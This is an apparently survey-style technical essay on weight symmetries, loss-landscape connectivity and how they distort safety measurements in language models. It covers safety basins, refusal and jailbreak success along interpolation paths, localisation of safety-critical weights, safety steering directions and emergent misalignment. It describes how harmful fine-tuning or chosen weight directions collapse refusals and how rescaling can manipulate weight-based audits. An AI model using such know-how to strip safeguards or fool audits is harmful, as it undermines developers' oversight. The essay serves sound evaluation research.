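Under the conjecture, a loss barrier between two models implies that their mechanisms differ. Certifying that two models have the same mechanism would require inferring sameness from the absence of a barrier, and that inference fails even for a model with two weights. Let the output be w₁a + w₂b, and suppose that a and b both equal the target throughout the training data. Weights (1, 0) use only a, and weights (0, 1) use only b. The weights add up to 1 everywhere on the line between them, so the training loss is zero along the whole path. But on the input a = 1, b = −1, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

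Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception and call such cases primarily theoretical. They also prove a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and fixed, equal output weights. If two such networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering makes them linearly connected. (Complexity here is the number of straight pieces needed to read the label off the feature.)

The proof uses the fact that each ReLU unit's contribution to the output can only bend upwards as the weights move along a line. Upward bends cannot cancel one another, and the output for each training example must stay constant along a zero-loss line, so no unit can switch on or off. Paired units must therefore be active on the same examples, but features of different complexity activate units at different rates.

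The paper presents this theorem as support for the conjecture, but the theorem proves the converse, that a difference implies a barrier. For the conjecture itself, the paper argues more loosely that two networks can be connected if equal shares of their units are active. Equal shares aren't enough. Suppose networks A and B each have two units and are given the same two examples. In A, a different unit is active on each example, while in B the first unit is active on both. Half the units are active in every case, but no reordering of the units makes the patterns match.

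The two hand-built networks that test x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders also pose a problem for the conjecture. They give identical outputs on the whole square, so they have the same invariances, but no reordering of their neurons removes the barrier between them. They would be a counterexample if the conjecture were not limited to solutions that gradient descent finds.

#### How good the matching has to be

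Lubana and colleagues matched units layer by layer, using their activations on photographs without the box. In a few trials, matching on photographs with the box made no noticeable difference. They left out rescaling because ordinary training rarely produces badly rescaled networks, which seems fair for their image classifiers. Transformers need more than permutations, since Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream and this removed barriers that remained after permuting.

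A barrier that remains after matching is therefore only as informative as the search was thorough. One sensible control is to run the same search on two models trained in the same way from different random starts. If a barrier of 0.4 remains between them, a barrier of 0.5 between two suspect models is very weak evidence that they differ.

### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly avoid the matching problem, because their units start in the same order. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT that differed only in random seed. When the researchers tried to match units within attention heads, the best permutation left every unit in place. They had expected the copies to be linearly connected, as in earlier work on images, but many pairs were not.

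The study used three tasks:

- MNLI (100 models) asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its diagnostic set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", which share every word although the second doesn't follow from the first.
- QQP (100 models) asks whether two questions mean the same. Its diagnostic set, PAWS, scrambles the word order.
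- CoLA (48 models) asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The diagnostic sentences come from linguistics papers not used in training.

For every pair of models, Juneja and colleagues computed a *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between them. This catches a bump that the usual barrier misses when the loss dips elsewhere on the line. They grouped the models by these gaps, measured on ordinary validation data, and then compared the groups:

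| Task and score | Ordinary data: larger cluster | Ordinary data: smaller cluster | Diagnostic data: larger cluster | Diagnostic data: smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with the correct labels | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clusters of MNLI models differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary data, but by twenty points on sentences with shared words. Even the better cluster's 30.1% is worse than guessing, so both rely on word overlap. The smaller cluster, of 12 models, tended to do better on another part of HANS, which tests for a shortcut based on grammatical phrases. The two clusters seem to use different sets of shortcuts.

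The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differ more on ordinary data than on PAWS, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. The smaller CoLA cluster is a single model. Distance between the weights also predicted generalisation very well, so the barrier may be a by-product of distance.

Juneja and colleagues also found a curved path connecting one model from each MNLI cluster. The ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along this path, while the loss on the shared-word sentences rose to a peak. On straight lines between the clusters, the ordinary loss peaked but the loss on those sentences had no matching peak, so neither loss predicted the other.

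The clusters may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa has the same architecture and longer pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on HANS. Training BERT's output layer before the rest of the network reduced both the gaps and the clustering.

### What later work found in language models

Safety tuning has provided a practical case of the supposedly theoretical exception, in which models joined by a low-loss path use different mechanisms. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that along straight paths between models with different safety tuning, accuracy on clean inputs held up while the success rate of attacks changed. Adding a jailbreak to a request is an intervention, so models that respond to it differently are mechanistically dissimilar, even though there was no barrier between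 them on clean inputs.

Models that behave differently in ordinary use can also be connected. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) blends an "Instruct" language model with a "Thinking" version trained to reason at length, and reports that the models in between are well-behaved.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) explains linear connectivity by the strongest directions in the weight matrices. Networks that branched after a shared period of training and stayed linearly connected were aligned in a small number of these directions, with near-zero alignment in the rest. Networks without a shared period of training were neither linearly connected nor aligned in this way. Ito and colleagues found something similar after weight matching, which aligned mainly the strong directions.

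There is less evidence on whether large language models form clusters as BERT did. The closest test concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a solution that fits the narrow data equally well but behaves better in other areas, and found no strong example. They tried 29 learning schedules, but only one model and one kind of data, so better-behaved solutions may exist elsewhere. They found no sign that changing the schedule easily leads to one.

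### Ordinary loss and rare inputs

A low-loss region depends on the dataset. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of all weights whose loss on that dataset is below a threshold, and argues that adding examples can only shrink it. This is guaranteed only if each example must meet the threshold separately. If the loss is averaged, adding easy examples can bring a bad model below the threshold.

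An experiment by Tian and colleagues shows that a model can be in a region of low training loss without generalizing. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97, using half of all possible sums. When that half was chosen at random, the model fitted the training sums first and learned the rest much later. They then changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always in the same half. In ten runs, the model still fitted its training half, but its accuracy on the other half stayed low.

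The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose one dataset contains ordinary text, and a second contains the same text plus harmful requests with proper refusals. If every example must meet the loss threshold, the second dataset's low-loss region lies inside the first's. A path can then leave the smaller region while staying in the larger one throughout, and no measurement on ordinary text will detect the departure.

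### Measuring refusal and honesty on the path

The remedy is to measure the behaviour itself at each point. For refusal, R, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, can replace the loss in the barrier formula. The resulting barrier should always be reported with the largest value of R on the line. If model A complies with no harmful requests and model B with 80%, a midpoint that complies with 40% adds nothing to the barrier but is still unsafe.

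*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) used 80 harmful prompts to measure attack success along the line between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of its chat version. The chat format has to stay the same at every point, or the test compares formats as well as weights. The base model repeated the system prompt, and a keyword detector counted the repeated words as refusals, so someone has to read a sample of the answers to check the scoring. With only 80 prompts, even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence.

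The points tested on the line need to be close together, because the same paper found that safety can collapse almost all at once when the weights leave a local region. *AsFT* (2025) defines such a region, or *safety basin*, by changing the weights in random directions and requiring attack success to stay below a threshold. Random directions show little about the path to a particular model. *LoX* (2025) instead plots attack success along directions taken from safety tuning and later fine-tuning. Comparing two models requires testing along the line between them.

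Equal refusal rates can come from different mechanisms. One model may react to alarming words and another to the purpose of the request. One can distinguish them by rewriting harmful requests in bland language, putting alarming words into harmless requests ("How do I kill a frozen program?"), and comparing the responses request by request. Lubana and colleagues call two models *mechanistically connected* if the loss also stays low along the path on every altered dataset. Applying the same requirement to refusal instead of loss would come much closer to supporting a claim of shared alignment, though it would cover only the alterations tested.

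Measuring honesty requires two rounds of questions at each point on the line, because a blended model that answers falsely may simply have lost the fact. The evaluator first asks factual questions neutrally and keeps those that every model on the line answers correctly. The evaluator then asks them again with a reason to answer falsely, such as a user who insists on the wrong answer or an instruction to close a sale. The share of answers that change from true to false can replace R in the formula.

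## Measurements on weights that change while the model does not

Tests of refusal and honesty use only a model's outputs, so rewriting its weights in an equivalent form can't change the results. Safety researchers also measure the weights themselves, including how far fine-tuning moved them, how much noise can be added to them before refusals fail, and which of them matter most for safety. These measurements can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

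### The invariance test

A quantity Q describes the model, and not only the file, if

Q(g·θ) = Q(θ)

for every function-preserving transformation g of the weights θ. A single failure shows that the model's function does not determine Q. Passing proves less, because a quantity can be invariant and still useless.

In the toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. This raises the sum of the squared weights from 15 to about 110 and moves the weights a distance of 9.2. Setting the second output weight to 0 changes the function but moves the weights by only 3.

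The table applies the test to common quantities. Its entries for distances and cosines hold when the same transformation acts on all the checkpoints. If it acts on only one of them, any of the three kinds of change can alter the result, which matters to anyone using weight similarity as evidence of descent.

| Quantity | Reordering units | Rescaling | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
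| Length (norm) of a weight matrix | Same | Changes | Same |
| Distance or cosine between weight changes | Same | Changes | Same |
| Length of a matrix's gradient | Same | Changes | Same |
| Sharpness of the loss | Same | Changes | Same |
| A neuron's number | Changes | Same | Same |
| A head's query–key product | Same | Same | Changes |
| Gradient with respect to a fixed input | Same | Same | Same |
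| Outputs | Same | Same | Same |

A rotation R of the residual stream turns a head's query–key product M into RMRᵀ, which changes the matrix's entries but not its singular values. Because tokens are not numbers, researchers usually compute a language model's input gradients with respect to the token vectors, which are themselves weights. Rotating the stream therefore rotates these gradients too, without changing their length.

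### Gradient scores

A gradient measures how fast the loss changes with each weight. Developers often treat a large gradient as a sign of importance, for instance when choosing which attention heads to *prune* (delete) to make a model smaller. Kim's *Same Function, Different Gradients* examines what happens to such choices when the weights change but the model's function does not.

Multiplying a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c leaves every attention score unchanged. The gradient of the query weights shrinks by a factor of c, because a step of fixed size is now a smaller fraction of the weights, and the gradient of the key weights grows by the same factor.

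The toy network shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose we score each unit by the length of the output's gradient with respect to the unit's two weights, at x = 1 for the first unit and x = −1 for the second. The first unit's gradients are 2 and 1, so it scores √5 ≈ 2.2. The second unit's gradients have sizes 3 and 1, so it scores √10 ≈ 3.2 and ranks higher. Rescaling the first unit by 10 changes its gradients to 0.2 and 10, which raises its score to about 10 and ranks it first.

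#### Any ranking is possible

Kim proves that rescaling can produce every possible ranking. Let p and q be the lengths of a head's query and key gradients. After rescaling by c, the combined score S satisfies

S² = p²/c² + c²q²

S² has a minimum of 2pq, at c² = p/q, and no maximum. One can produce a chosen ranking by picking a target score for each head, in the desired order and above every head's minimum, and solving for each head's c. The theorem requires both gradients to be nonzero and each head to have its own free scale. In grouped-query attention, it applies to whole groups of heads.

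Kim applied this construction to a trained DistilBERT, a small language model, and exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer. The scales ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and every output score changed by less than 0.00001.

#### What the audits found

Kim then checked how much rescaling affects practical decisions. In each audit, Kim rescaled a trained model's heads, confirmed that the predictions stayed the same, and compared the heads' gradient rankings before and after. Across 66 audits of single layers in language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was 1/3, so at the median, two of the three heads changed.

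The most striking result came from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim pruned the 22 heads with the lowest gradient scores, computing the scores once from the original weights and once from a rescaled copy. The two lists differed in four heads. Accuracy was 50.92%, about chance, after pruning with the original weights' scores, and 94.84% with the rescaled copy's. Keeping a checkpoint in its original form therefore does not ensure that gradient scores will identify the right heads to prune.

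This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the rescalings deliberately. Eight public checkpoints needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices, although those figures are for whole blocks of weights, and individual heads could be further out of balance. Mild rescaling disrupted the rankings less than strong rescaling did, with average top-three overlaps of 0.787 and 0.512 in 324 audits of DistilBERT. But on one paraphrase task, even mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points after pruning.

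Larger rescalings also occur in practice. Some methods for storing weights at lower precision first move scale from one matrix to another, so any ranking of heads later computed from the weights depends partly on that step.

#### Scores that cancel scale

Multiplying each weight by its own gradient cancels the scale. In the toy network, the product for the first unit's input weight is 1 × 2 = 2 before rescaling and 10 × 0.2 = 2 afterwards. Several established pruning scores use such products, so Kim's result on raw gradients does not apply to them.

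The products of weight and gradient can still change when a transformation mixes weights. Suppose a head without rotary position embeddings has two query weights (1, 1) and two key weights (1, −1), and the input is 1. The attention score is 1 − 1 = 0, and its gradient with respect to the queries is (1, −1), so the absolute products add up to 2. Rotating queries and keys by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0) and (0, −√2). The attention score is still 0, but the absolute products now add up to 0.

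Kim tests or proposes several remedies. The last column of the table concerns changes of basis within a head or a LoRA adapter.

| Score | Unchanged by rescaling | Unchanged by changes of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the raw gradient | No | Rotations only |
| Sum of absolute weight × gradient products | Yes | No |
| Length of a matrix × length of its gradient | Yes | Rotations only |
| Raw gradient after balancing the paired matrices | Yes | Rotations only |
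| Gradient of the matrices' product | Yes | Yes |
| Change in output when the head is removed | Yes | Yes |

Balancing rescales each pair of matrices until both have the same length. Removing a head and measuring the change in the outputs is the most direct method, but it requires a separate run of the model for every head. Balancing, head removal and the product of the two lengths each gave a top-three overlap of 1 in all 66 audits.

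The gradient of the product handles any invertible change of basis. For a product BA, let D_A and D_B be the gradients of the two factors, and write P = BᵀB, Q = AAᵀ and Ψ = D_A Aᵀ. The score I satisfies

I² = tr(P⁻¹D_A D_Aᵀ) + tr(Q⁻¹D_Bᵀ D_B) − tr(Q⁻¹ΨᵀP⁻¹Ψ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If A and B are single numbers, this reduces to the squared derivative of the loss with respect to BA, which does not depend on how the product is split. The score applies to the product as a whole and can't rank the components inside it.

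An invariant ranking is not necessarily a good one. After balancing, the same heads were always removed from the original and rescaled models, but Kim notes that removing them could still harm accuracy.

### Sharpness

A loss minimum is *sharp* if small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and *flat* if they don't. According to a long-standing hypothesis, networks at flat minima do better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that rescaling changes sharpness without changing the network's behaviour on any data.

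Let a and b be the input and output weights of the toy network's first unit, and let the loss be the squared error at x = 1, where the target is 2. The loss is (ab − 2)², and its greatest curvature where the loss is zero is 2(a² + b²). This curvature is 10 for the weights (1, 2) and about 200 for the equivalent weights (10, 0.2). Dinh and colleagues prove that a ReLU network at any minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalent copies with arbitrarily large curvature.

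Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead of its curvature doesn't help. In the example, the weights with ab close to 2 form a strip along a curve. The strip narrows as a grows but never ends, and its area is infinite. The volume is also infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless one of its weight matrices is zero, so by this measure all such minima are equally flat.

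Despite this objection, raw flatness may still correlate with generalisation among networks trained in similar ways, since they rarely differ by extreme rescaling. But the objection rules out raw flatness as an explanation of why a network generalises. Later work has mostly tried to fix the measure. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because attention has many more symmetries than older architectures, and redefines sharpness to account for them. It is still uncertain how well sharpness predicts generalisation, since *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

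### Safety basins

Research on *safety basins* addresses the same kind of question about refusal. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* added random noise to the weights of four chat models and found a safety basin in each. Safety collapsed suddenly at the edge of the basin, while general abilities declined gradually as the noise grew.

The paper summarises the result in a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the attack success rate over the noisy models. The formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds. Taken literally, it therefore measures the basin's depth more than its width, and a narrow basin where no attack succeeds would score as high as a wide one. The paper describes the score as an average depth. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats it as a volume, but by the argument of Dinh and colleagues, the true volume of the safe region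 would be infinite for any model with a free scale.

The evidence that VISAGE predicts the risk from fine-tuning is thin. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 85.32 and Vicuna 7B scored 73.26. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. The model with the higher score complied less often, but this is a small difference between only two models. The score also depends on more than the weights. Removing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) lowered the score of one version of Mistral 7B from 74.11 to 20.78.

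Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and larger basins in larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B at a noise level of 0.01, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged. But a basin that is wide in random directions gives little protection against someone who chooses the direction. A search for the worst direction found one along which every ability collapsed after a very short distance, and fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety while leaving other abilities intact.

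Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a smoothed version of the model, the size of the basin limits the damage any fine-tuning can do. Because such a bound compares distances in weight space, it can hold for every equivalent copy of the weights and still be tight for one copy and nearly uninformative for another.

#### Which rescalings the noise allows for

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* tries to correct for scale. It draws a random direction d and adjusts the part d_i that belongs to layer i:

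d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

Here ‖θ_i‖ is the length of that layer's weights, so noise of size 0.1 moves every layer by a tenth of its length. What this scaling corrects depends on how we define a layer. Suppose first that each weight matrix is its own layer.

Multiplying all of a layer's query weights by c and dividing all its key weights by c scales the noise in the same way. The noisy queries become c times as large and the noisy keys 1/c times as large, so the attention scores stay the same and the correction works perfectly for this rescaling.

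Scaling noise to each weight matrix's norm fails as a test of fragility when attention heads have different scales. If two heads have query and key weights of length 1, and the noise added to each matrix is 10% of the matrix's norm, the noise spreads evenly over the matrix and each head's weights move by about 10% of their length. Multiplying the first head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves the model's function unchanged, but the query matrix now has norm 10.05, almost all of it from the first head. Each head then receives query noise of length about 0.71, which is 7% of the first head's query length and 71% of the second's. In the key matrix the percentages are reversed. Each head now has one set of weights that moves by 71%, so the model looks far more fragile than before.

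The same reasoning gives the other cases:

| Change to the weights | Plain random noise | Noise scaled to each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units or heads | Same basin | Same basin |
| Rotating the residual stream | Same basin | Same basin |
| One factor for a whole matrix, its inverse for the partner | Changes | Same basin |
| A separate factor for each head or unit | Changes | Changes |
| A general invertible change to values and outputs | Changes | Changes |

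Rotations don't affect the measurement on average, because random Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, although the result for a single draw can differ. Chen and colleagues use plain noise, so the middle column applies to their basins. If a "layer" means all the matrices in a transformer layer, scaled noise doesn't correct even for the change in the third row. It also doesn't correct for moving the gains of a normalisation step into the neighbouring matrices, as compression methods do before rotating a model, because this rescales individual columns.

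These conclusions follow from the formulas, but none of the basin studies tested them on a rescaled chat model. The effect is probably small when all the models are fine-tuned from one base model, since their scales are nearly the same. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, uses VISAGE to compare repair methods on a single Qwen model. Ranking Llama against Mistral is riskier because differences in how their weights are scaled can affect the score. Balancing every head and unit before adding noise should remove the dependence on scale, but this is also untested.

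#### Directions inside the basin

*AsFT* replaces random directions with the *alignment direction*, the weights of a safety-tuned model minus those of its base model. It reports that moving the weights along this direction keeps the model safe, and that harmful fine-tuning moves them almost orthogonally to it. The method therefore penalises the orthogonal part of a fine-tuning update.

Rescaling does not preserve right angles between weight changes. In the toy network's first unit, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Rescaling by 10 turns them into (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which point in almost the same direction. A developer who applied the penalty to a rescaled copy would therefore penalise different updates.

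The reported angles are also hard to interpret. *AsFT* reports an average cosine with the alignment direction of 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random directions, and concludes that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal. But a formula in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* implies that a random direction in 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001. Against that baseline, the harmful updates are less orthogonal to the alignment direction than a random direction would be.

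Orthogonality to the alignment direction also cannot be what makes an update harmful, because nearly every random direction is orthogonal to it and models tolerate a fair amount of random noise. Exact symmetries add millions more directions in which the weights can move without changing what the model computes. The penalty still reduced harmful answers in the paper's experiments, by 17 percentage points on average in one comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. It may work partly because it restrains fine-tuning in general.

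### Where safety sits in the weights

Several groups have tried to find the parts of a model responsible for its refusals, so that developers can protect or strengthen them. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score each weight θ_i by

|σ(θ_i) · ∂S/∂θ_i|

where S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that an answer to a harmful request is safe. The factor σ is a standard deviation estimated from the checkpoint and stands for how much the weight is likely to vary. The highest scores in ordinary language models were concentrated in the value matrices of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, the high scores moved to the feed-forward blocks of late layers.

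To check the scores, Qi and colleagues added noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights in Llama 3 8B. Attack success on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. It reached at most 37.6% with weights chosen by earlier scores and 15.6% with weights chosen at random. This is good evidence that the selected weights are sensitive in that file, but weaker evidence that safety is stored there, because the score itself estimates sensitivity to small changes.

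If σ describes a whole matrix, this score, like the scaled noise, corrects for rescaling the whole matrix but not for rescaling a single head. Doubling an entire value matrix doubles σ and halves the gradients, so the score stays the same. Doubling one head's values halves that head's gradients without doubling σ, so the ranking can shift. The claim about value matrices has a further problem, because a head's function depends only on the product of its value and output matrices. How much of the head's safety is attributed to each matrix therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to factor that product.

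Claims about single weights depend on how the residual stream is rotated. Suppose a neuron reads only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, with weights (1, 0). Deleting the first weight disconnects it. If the stream and the weights are both rotated by 45 degrees, the neuron computes the same function with weights (0.71, 0.71), but deleting the first weight now leaves it with half its original signal plus half of the original second coordinate.

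Neurons and heads hold up better, since equivalent copies can renumber or rescale them but usually can't blend one with another. This table applies the test to claims of the kinds found in the literature:

| Claim about safety | What can change it | A version that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1,204 in layer 12 supports refusal | Reordering | Identify the neuron by when it is active |
| These heads have the largest gradients on harmful requests | Rescaling | Removing these heads lowers the refusal rate |
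| These individual weights carry safety | Rotating the residual stream | A claim about whole neurons or heads |
| Value matrices matter more than output matrices | Rescaling or mixing within heads | A claim about the value–output product |
| The third component of a LoRA adapter carries refusal | Mixing the components | A claim about the whole adapter |
| Middle layers matter most | Nothing, if the test removes or replaces whole layers | The same claim |

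Kim proves that deleting one numbered component of a LoRA adapter can change the product of the adapter's matrices by any amount from that product's smallest nonzero singular value upwards, depending on how the product is factored.

A claim that fails the test can still be useful. Qi and colleagues lowered attack success from 41.2% to 5.2% by fine-tuning only the top-scoring 1% of weights in the base version of Llama 3 8B, while fine-tuning a random 1% lowered it to 32.7%. This result holds regardless of what the scores mean. The rotation that training produces is also not random, so a pattern in the original coordinates may reveal something about how training built the model. But it is a mistake to apply the list of weights to a rescaled or rotated copy, or to present it as a fact about how the model refuses.

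No published test has yet put a safety-localisation score through an audit like Kim's, which covered classifiers and small language models but not refusal. Such a check could run as follows:

1. Make several copies of a chat model by reordering its neurons and heads, rescaling each head and neuron, and rotating the residual stream, using only changes that its architecture allows.
2. Confirm that the copies give the same next-token probabilities on fixed texts, including harmful requests and refusals. Comparing long generated answers is less reliable, because tiny rounding differences can grow from one token to the next.
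3. Run the localisation method on each copy, translate the results back to the original numbering, and measure how far the selections overlap.
4. Remove or freeze the selected parts in each copy, and compare the effects on attack success and on ordinary tasks.

If the selections disagree in the third step but the effects in the fourth are similar, the method may be finding interchangeable parts of a widespread mechanism. If the effects also differ, the developer should not rely on the method to decide what to protect. Agreement in both steps would mean the method has found a property of the model, though the selected parts might still do much besides refusing, which the results on ordinary tasks help to show.

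## Comparing neurons, features and safety directions across models

Interpretability researchers often tie a safety finding to a specific neuron or direction inside a model. For example, a neuron may be active on requests for weapons, or a direction in the residual stream may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A search for the same neuron or direction in another model can fail because the networks use different coordinates, or because the method that found it gives different results each time it runs, even on one network. Matching can correct for different coordinates, but not for an unstable method.

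### When a number or a direction keeps its meaning

"Neuron 512" is the 512th row of a weight matrix. The 512th rows of two models trained from different random weights don't correspond to each other, because hidden units end up in a different order in each run.

Directions can differ even more between equivalent models. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and harmful prompts lie further along (1, 0) than harmless ones. If we rotate the stream by 90 degrees and adjust the weights to match, the model behaves as before, but harmful prompts now lie further along (0, 1). A detector using (1, 0) would measure something unrelated to harm. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d = 4,096, so a direction copied between unrelated coordinate systems should have almost no effect.

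Fine-tuning normally preserves the base model's coordinates, because it changes the weights only slightly and swapping two neurons would not lower the loss. For instance, the fine-tuned copies of BERT that Juneja and colleagues compared did not need their neurons reordered. Directions often carry over too. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) cites work by Stolfo et al. in which steering vectors computed on instruction-tuned models also worked in the related base models.

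Fine-tuning can still change how a direction affects a model's behavior. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) compute a safety direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. The activations for the two kinds of prompt overlapped heavily, and strengthening the resulting direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 50.0% to 33.6%. When they computed the direction with a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, strengthening it raised refusals to 86.0%. A safety direction therefore needs to be tested again after fine-tuning, even though it needs no matching.

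### The axes that Adam favours

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the residual stream had no preferred axes, a large feature would usually spread over all the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of these outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

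They measured the effect with *kurtosis*. For entries that average zero, this is the mean of their fourth powers divided by the square of the mean of their squares. It should be about 3 if features point in random directions, because the entries then follow a bell curve. If one entry out of 1,280 held the whole activation, the kurtosis would be close to 1,280. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but randomly rotating those activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

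Elhage and colleagues then ruled out several possible causes of the outliers. LayerNorm treats the coordinates slightly unequally, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that has no preferred axes. Rounding error might also favour some axes, but rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The outliers disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. These results left Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, as the main suspected cause, though the researchers did not test it directly.

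Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam moves along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.4, 2.8) and Adam again moves along (1, 1), but in the original coordinates that step is (1.4, 0). Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both coordinate systems.

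In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, although it comes from one small model.

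The rotation symmetry is still exact, but Adam makes training more likely to produce some of the equivalent forms than others. Two runs may therefore differ by less than an arbitrary rotation. However, Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so it does not make outliers more likely to appear at the same coordinate, such as 512, in both runs. The order and signs of the axes can still differ between runs.

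### One network, many dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, with nonnegative coefficients. Each direction is a feature, and people label it by reading the texts that activate it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Since the language model never changed, its weight symmetries could not cause any differences between the SAEs' features. An SAE's features can come in any order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output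 weights both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs that use ReLU with a penalty on total activation overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which keeps only the k largest activations.

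Features without a partner were often easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. Its nearest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature. A shared seed can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose point out that an earlier study matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using SAEs that had all started from the same seed.

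#### Different features in the same subspace

Two SAEs can have no matching features and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose a concept varies within a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reach every point in the plane without negative coefficients. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, below the 0.7 standard for a match.

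Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. Most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. This is much higher than in the earlier study, but their dictionaries were at most half the size of the Pythia ones, and they matched features using only the output directions.

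The unstable features were individually unpredictable, but together they occupied similar regions in every run. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features from their directions did almost as well on another SAE. However, these regions were large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a random vector's squared length on average, so only overlap between runs beyond this level is informative.

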